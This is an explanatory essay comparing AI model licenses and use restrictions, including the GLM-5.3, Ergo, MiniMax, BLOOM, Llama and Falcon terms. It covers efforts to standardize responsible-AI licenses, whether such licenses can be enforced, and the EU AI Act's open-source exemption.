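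There is a good argument for letting TII update its list of banned uses, because developers and users discover some dangers only after a model is released. When BigCode added its ban on malware in 2023, the change applied only to models released under the new license. TII could quickly add such a ban for every Falcon 3 user. It could also correct its mistakes, for instance by limiting "living beings" to people.

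The objection seems stronger, at least for the clause as TII wrote it. The company selling to clinics will check TII's website for updates and might choose another model to avoid the risk, but someone who uses Falcon to write malware won't check. A notice period for existing products would have answered much of the objection while still allowing updates. TII's power to update the policy has made little difference so far. The policy for Falcon 180B still has its September 2023 heading, and the one for Falcon 3 contains the same four items.

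### Custom licenses in 2026

Developers were still writing their own license terms in 2026, and several restricted hosting. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. It had delayed the release because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The license is nonetheless one of the least restrictive custom licenses. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes it as the MIT license almost word for word with one added condition, so it has no list of forbidden uses.

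That condition applies to companies that sell others direct access to models, for inference or fine-tuning. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. As noze notes, products that build the model into specific features are exempt, as are services that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts.

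Z.ai's security review seems closer to a safety measure than a royalty is, and it covers the largest hosts, which reach the most people. It doesn't cover a host with $9 billion in revenue or a criminal who rents a server. Z.ai sets the scope of the review, so it could also use it to keep a large competitor out. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT license and requires no review.

When Amazon (2026) released its coding model Ergo on December 1, it argued that open weights put customers in control of their AI. The license allows customers to use the model commercially, modify it and sell the result. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German AI site, explains that companies that host the model for others need a separate contract once their revenue reaches $20 million in twelve months. This includes all revenue of the company and its affiliates, even if it is unrelated to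 Ergo. A supermarket chain with that much revenue would need a contract to sell API access to Ergo as a sideline, but a software firm of the same size could use Ergo for its own support chat without one.

Amazon sells access to Ergo through its own cloud service, so its larger competitors need its permission to offer the same model. Open Future suspected something similar of the Falcon clause in 2023, but it had to guess at a partnership, whereas Amazon wrote Ergo's terms itself.

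Ergo also has the longest list of use restrictions among these licenses, and Amazon put it in the same document as the license. KIberblick reports bans on fraud, attacking other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. For consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, Amazon requires human oversight, testing and a notice to end users. BigScience's terms ban medical advice, TII's don't mention it, and Amazon's set conditions on it. The day after the release, KIberblick found that versions of Ergo with the safeguards removed were already circulating on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, although using them breaches the license.

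MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lets people use its M2.7 model for non-commercial purposes on terms like those of MIT, but requires written authorization before any commercial use (MiniMax, 2026). TII also required permission for commercial use in May 2023, but it published a default royalty. Under the *LFM License* of the American company Liquid AI, a company loses its commercial rights once its annual revenue exceeds $10 million, whether or not it hosts anything. Liquid AI says it wants to be able to charge enterprises.

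Three imaginary companies illustrate the differences. The first has $50 million in revenue and builds the model into its own software. The second has $30 million in revenue and sells API access. The third also sells API access but has $100 billion in revenue.

| License | Software company, $50 million | Host, $30 million | Host, $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | Free | TII's permission | TII's permission |
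| Falcon 3 | Free | Free | Free |
| GLM-5.3 | Free | Free | Z.ai's security review |
| Ergo | Free | Contract with Amazon | Contract with Amazon |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax's authorization | MiniMax's authorization | MiniMax's authorization |
| Liquid AI's LFM models | No commercial rights | No commercial rights | No commercial rights |

A single developer's models can carry different terms. MiniMax's music model Music 3 is free for commercial use by companies with less than $20 million in yearly revenue, according to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing*. Comfy, which sells MiniMax licenses, publishes no price list for companies above that limit. The license file for Music 3 also mentions Apache 2.0 because MiniMax built the model on Qwen3-8B, which carries that license. Comfy says people often mistakenly believe that Music 3 itself is under Apache.

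## License fragmentation and the attempts to standardize

Suppose a firm wants to fine-tune a language model on medical literature and sell its advice through an API. Clinics and app developers would send patients' questions to a single shared copy of the model. The firm is considering a Llama 3 model, Falcon 180B and a derivative of BLOOM. For each model, a different license clause determines whether the firm can offer this service.

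### One medical service under three licenses

BLOOM's license, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, allows anyone to host the model for others. However, item 12 of the attached list of restrictions forbids using the model or a derivative for medical advice, so a medical advice API would breach the license even if a doctor checked every answer.

The Llama 3 license does not restrict hosting by a firm of this size. Item 1(d) of Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", including medicine. The firm can go ahead if it has any license the law requires for giving medical advice, obtains any consent the law requires for handling health data, and tells users about known dangers of the system.

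TII's policy for Falcon 180B doesn't mention medicine, although its general ban on illegal uses would cover unlicensed practice. The obstacle here is Section 9 of TII's license, which requires TII's permission for a shared API. The firm wouldn't need that permission to sell patients a finished symptom-checking app instead.

| Model | Medical advice | Shared API | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
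| BLOOM derivative | Banned | Free | Cannot offer the service |
| Llama 3 | Free for a licensed practice | Free | Can offer it if properly licensed |
| Falcon 180B | Free where legal | Needs permission | Must apply to TII |

Suppose the firm uses all three, with Llama drafting each answer, Falcon checking it and BLOOM translating it into French. Each license covers only its own model. TII can approve the hosting, but it can't waive BigScience's ban on medical advice, so the firm still can't sell the service. The firm could argue that BLOOM only translates, but the patient would be reading medical advice that BLOOM generated.

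A service that combines BLOOM, Falcon and Llama has to comply with all three licenses. BLOOM's is the strictest on medicine, Falcon's on hosting and Llama's on military use.

Training one model on another's outputs raises further licensing problems. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the Llama 3 license restricts using the model to improve other language models, a restriction Meta dropped with Llama 3.1. The firm would have to track which Llama version generated each training example. If it instead trained its Llama model to imitate BLOOM's outputs, BLOOM's ban on medical advice would apply to that model too.

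### Sorting 77 clauses into 22 types

In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) studied how much such licenses differ. They sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses, including those of BigScience, Llama 2 and Falcon, into 22 types. Almost all the licenses had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most had something on privacy. Only some dealt with health care or military uses. The researchers welcomed the spread of these licenses but argued that without standardization they would confuse users and become less effective.

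The licenses differ more than the 22 types suggest. The type for medical advice exempts supervised research and use overseen by medical professionals, but BLOOM's license contains neither exception. None of the types covers the ban on practicing a profession without a license in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. Defamation appears under the heading of discrimination, so Falcon's policy has an entry there although it never mentions discrimination. A firm that relied on the types instead of the licenses could easily misjudge whether its medical service is allowed.

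The evidence that users are confused is too thin to support the argument. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers and developers, all of whom had released projects under such licenses. One said it was difficult "for someone to know the difference between license A and B". Another said that licensing was "not our expertise". The study didn't interview the people who have to obey the licenses.

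Mistakes by specialists are perhaps better evidence. The 2024 paper describes Llama 2's commercial threshold as 700 million monthly users of the model, but the threshold applies to users of the licensee's products. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) cites a research-only license called "AIPubs OpenRAIL", but a license limited to research cannot be an OpenRAIL under the RAIL Initiative's naming scheme, which two of the paper's authors helped write.

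### More models, a smaller share

Hugging Face records a model's license if the uploader provides one. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues found 174,163 models with a license. RAILs covered 41,700 of them, or 24.0%, compared with 38.1% for Apache and 17.5% for MIT. Sixteen months earlier, RAILs had covered 209 models, about 1%.

Image generators were the most common type among those 41,700 models, because Stable Diffusion had a RAIL and anyone who published a fine-tuned version had to keep its restrictions. The total therefore overstates how often developers chose use restrictions. RAILs ranked lower by downloads than by number of models, in fourth place behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

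For the 2025 follow-up, McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of which had licenses. They reported that 12.1% had RAILs and 61.5% had open source licenses. These must be shares of the licensed models, since 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than 650,000. On that reading, about 78,000 models had RAILs.

| Date | Models with a license | RAIL | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 174,163 | 41,700 (24.0%) | 55.6% (Apache and MIT only) |
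| 2025 | Almost 650,000 | About 78,000 (12.1%) | 61.5% |

The number of RAIL models nearly doubled, but their share halved because the total number of licensed models almost quadrupled. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, which is true of the number of models, but use restrictions had become less common among licensed models by 2025.

The two studies may not count the same licenses. The 2024 study listed 3,566 Llama 2 models separately from its RAILs, whereas the 2025 paper does not distinguish RAILs from other licenses with behavioral-use clauses. Adding the Llama 2 models to the earlier count raises it to 45,266, or 26.0%. The share therefore fell by about half whether or not the later figure includes Llama.

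The most recent count, *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) by the software analysts RedMonk, covers about 2.9 million models scanned in May. Almost 70% of them had no license, which leaves a careful user worse off than a confusing license does, because nobody has given permission to use the model at all. Of the licensed models, more than two thirds had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative. OpenRAIL was the third most common license family, after Apache and MIT.

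RedMonk warns that some license labels are wrong. Some uploaders trained a model using Llama and labeled it Apache-licensed, although they had no right to offer it on those terms. Anyone who relied on the label would miss Meta's restrictions. Some Kimi and Mistral models have a "Modified MIT License" whose changes make it neither MIT nor open source.

### What the variety costs

The most obvious burden of fragmentation is that somebody has to read each license. SK Telecom, a Korean telecom company, wrote the *BigScience RAIL Guide* to help people apply the BigScience license. The guide sorts possible uses into groups. Automatic loan decisions are forbidden. A chatbot that counsels students needs an expert's review because it comes close to medical or psychological advice. A tool that recommends job applicants to a human recruiter is referred to the office that handles open source questions.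 The guide is sensible, but it covers only one license, so a company that also uses Llama and Falcon has to repeat the exercise for each.

Some license terms can't be reconciled. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a common copyleft license for software, forbids anyone who passes on the software from adding further restrictions, but an OpenRAIL requires such restrictions. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that a developer whose project depends on GPL code may be unable to license the result under an OpenRAIL. Following the strictest terms doesn't solve this, because complying with either license would breach the other.

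The Open Source Initiative would still object if everyone adopted the same RAIL. In its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James defines the freedoms at stake as using, studying, modifying and sharing a system without asking the rights holder. Any list of forbidden uses limits the freedom to use the system, however clearly it is worded.

The dispute is partly about a name. At a webinar summarized in the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, some argued for calling restricted models "responsible source" to avoid diluting the meaning of "open source". That would spare users some surprises, and RAIL's supporters could accept it without giving up anything of substance. The objection to calling these models open source is also practical. An OSI-approved license assures programmers that no purpose is off limits, so they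 don't have to check a list of restrictions, and no license with behavioral-use clauses can offer that assurance.

Besides an approved license, the Open Source Initiative expects the developer of an "Open Source AI" system to release the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it. Most open-weight models under Apache or MIT licenses don't meet these requirements. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even OLMo 2, a language model from the research institute Ai2, would not qualify, but the Open Source Initiative presents the Olmo model as an example of Open Source AI.

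### Standardized customization

McDuff and colleagues proposed "standardized customization" rather than a single license for everyone. Developers would choose the restrictions that suit their model from a shared list with fixed wording. A robotics developer they interviewed, for example, needed a restriction on destroying people or property, which makes little sense for a translation model.

The RAIL Initiative launched an online license generator in March 2024. The user chooses research-only, proprietary or open release terms, then selects what the license covers. Ten restrictions are mandatory and fifteen are optional. The generator records each license with its own identifier and the template version, so anyone can check the text later.

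McDuff and colleagues report that people created 308 licenses with the license generator in fourteen months, not counting obvious tests. About half of the users customized the restrictions. Research-only licenses were the most popular, and nearly half of the licenses covered source code.

These licenses add to the variety if each is counted as a separate text. Fifteen optional clauses allow 32,768 combinations, even before the user decides on research or commercial use. By comparison, Creative Commons, whose license chooser McDuff and colleagues used as a model, has six main licenses. McDuff and colleagues warned in 2024 that too many options could confuse both the people who choose a license and those who must follow it. They suggested grouping the restrictions by subject and marking them with icons.

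Because the wording of each clause is fixed, the number of possible combinations matters less. A lawyer who has studied the 25 clauses once can read any generated license by checking which of them it contains. If the medical firm combined three models with such licenses, it could merge the three lists of clauses. With BLOOM, Llama and Falcon, it has to interpret three different texts and decide whether "medical advice" and "unlicensed practice" cover the same service.

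The generator's benefit therefore depends on who uses it, and the large developers still write their own terms. It also doesn't address commercial terms. Even with standard wording for use restrictions, the firm wouldn't know whether TII will approve its API. The popularity of research-only licenses suggests that many users of the generator want commercial limits too.

McDuff and colleagues see signs that the existing licenses are converging. They measured how many pairs of consecutive words different licenses share in their behavioral-use clauses. Some licenses were almost identical, and most shared at least 10% of their word pairs with at least one other. Ten percent is not much for legal texts on the same subject, and common phrases probably account for part of it. The measure also can't show whether two clauses prohibit the same uses. Deleting the words about effect from BigScience's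 ban on discrimination, for example, would barely change the overlap, but it would change which products the license allows.

A formal standard could help with definitions. In 2022 the RAIL Initiative was working on one with the standards association of the IEEE, an engineers' organization, which has since published it as IEEE 2840. The project aimed to set out what drafters of responsible AI licenses should consider, including common definitions for the parts of an AI system, rather than to provide a single license text. McDuff and colleagues expect the standard to make licenses more coherent and easier to track. But following it is voluntary, and a developer that wants its own hosting threshold gains little from a standard for use restrictions.

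### Would a standard clause be enforceable?

Even a well-written standard restriction may be unenforceable. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that copyright largely doesn't protect model weights or outputs. Weights may count as purely functional, like a procedure, and a developer with no rights in them may have nothing to license.

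A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but Henderson and Lemley point out that in the United States, federal copyright law can override state contract law when a contract tries to create something like a copyright that Congress didn't grant. Courts disagree about how far this goes. Henderson and Lemley expect restrictions on competition, such as a ban on training rival models, to be even harder to enforce than restrictions on harmful use, such as a ban on harassment. They also find that federal laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection offer developers little help.

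When Henderson and Lemley wrote their article, no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce terms restricting how AI is used, although people often broke them and some platforms had suspended accounts. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, partly because private restrictions can deter honest research and limit competition. They acknowledge that this would leave developers with even fewer ways to stop misuse.

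The lack of lawsuits doesn't prove that the terms are void. But if courts won't enforce a ban because the developer owns nothing, standardizing its wording won't help. Policymakers have still relied on these terms. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models could reduce equity in areas such as health care and housing, Meta pointed to the high-risk uses its Llama 2 policy prohibits.

Even an enforceable clause is of little use if nobody notices the breach. McDuff and colleagues explain that existing software can scan code for licensed components but can't detect how people use them. If the medical firm ignored BLOOM's license, BigScience would see only an API that answers health questions. A fingerprint, a hidden pattern that identifies a model, might reveal that the API runs on BLOOM, and a watermark could identify text that BLOOM produced. McDuff and colleagues consider such methods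 promising but not yet adequate. They also suggest a public place to report violations, which would help small laboratories that can't monitor how their models are used.

Some developers may therefore prefer to weaken a model's abilities in dangerous areas before releasing it. This could limit misuse even by people who never read the license, at least until somebody fine-tunes the abilities back in.

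### Developers that dropped their restrictions

Several developers have gone back to standard open licenses. DeepSeek released its V3 model with behavioral-use clauses but released its later R1 model under the MIT license. Ai2 first released Dolma, a dataset for training language models, under its own ImpACT license, which restricted use. It later switched to ODC-By, a database license that mainly requires attribution. According to McDuff and colleagues, the switch allowed Ai2 to release the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

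Google released its Gemma models under its own terms, with a separate list of prohibited uses, until it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. Microsoft publishes its Phi models under an open source license and asks users to take care in high-risk applications, but does not require it.

The Linux Foundation now offers its own standard, OpenMDW, a permissive license written for AI models that covers weights, code, data and documentation together and has no list of forbidden uses. By August 2026, OpenMDW (2026) counted 48 groups of releases under the license from 12 publishers, excluding copies and conversions by other people. This count comes from the license's promoters, though it is stricter than a count of every upload. Nvidia accounted for 30 of the 48 groups, so adoption depends heavily on one company, but the coding company Poolside and the model developer Arcee AI also use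 the license.

The developers that have agreed on a common license text have mostly chosen one without use restrictions. But not all developers have moved in that direction. Stability AI's image models went from a license with use restrictions to an open source one and back, and Amazon and Meta both released large models under new custom licenses in late 2026.

### The European Union's open source exemption

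Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's choice of license also affects its legal obligations. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts them if they publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open source license. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

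In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on which licenses qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. A license does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, sets a threshold based on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for particular uses. Llama's 700-million-user clause therefore disqualifies it, and Falcon 180B's hosting restriction very probably would too.

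The Commission is more lenient toward behavioral-use clauses than the Open Source Initiative. Its guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. This resembles the distinction Open Future drew in 2023 between restrictions meant to reduce risk and those that limit competition.

An OpenRAIL license has no commercial limits, so whether it qualifies for the exemption depends on its list of banned uses. BLOOM's flat ban on medical advice would be hard to defend as proportionate, since it applies to supervised clinics as well as unqualified practitioners. BigCode's later version is more likely to qualify because it bans medical advice only as a substitute for a professional's. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and a developer that wants to be certain of the exemption can choose Apache or MIT.
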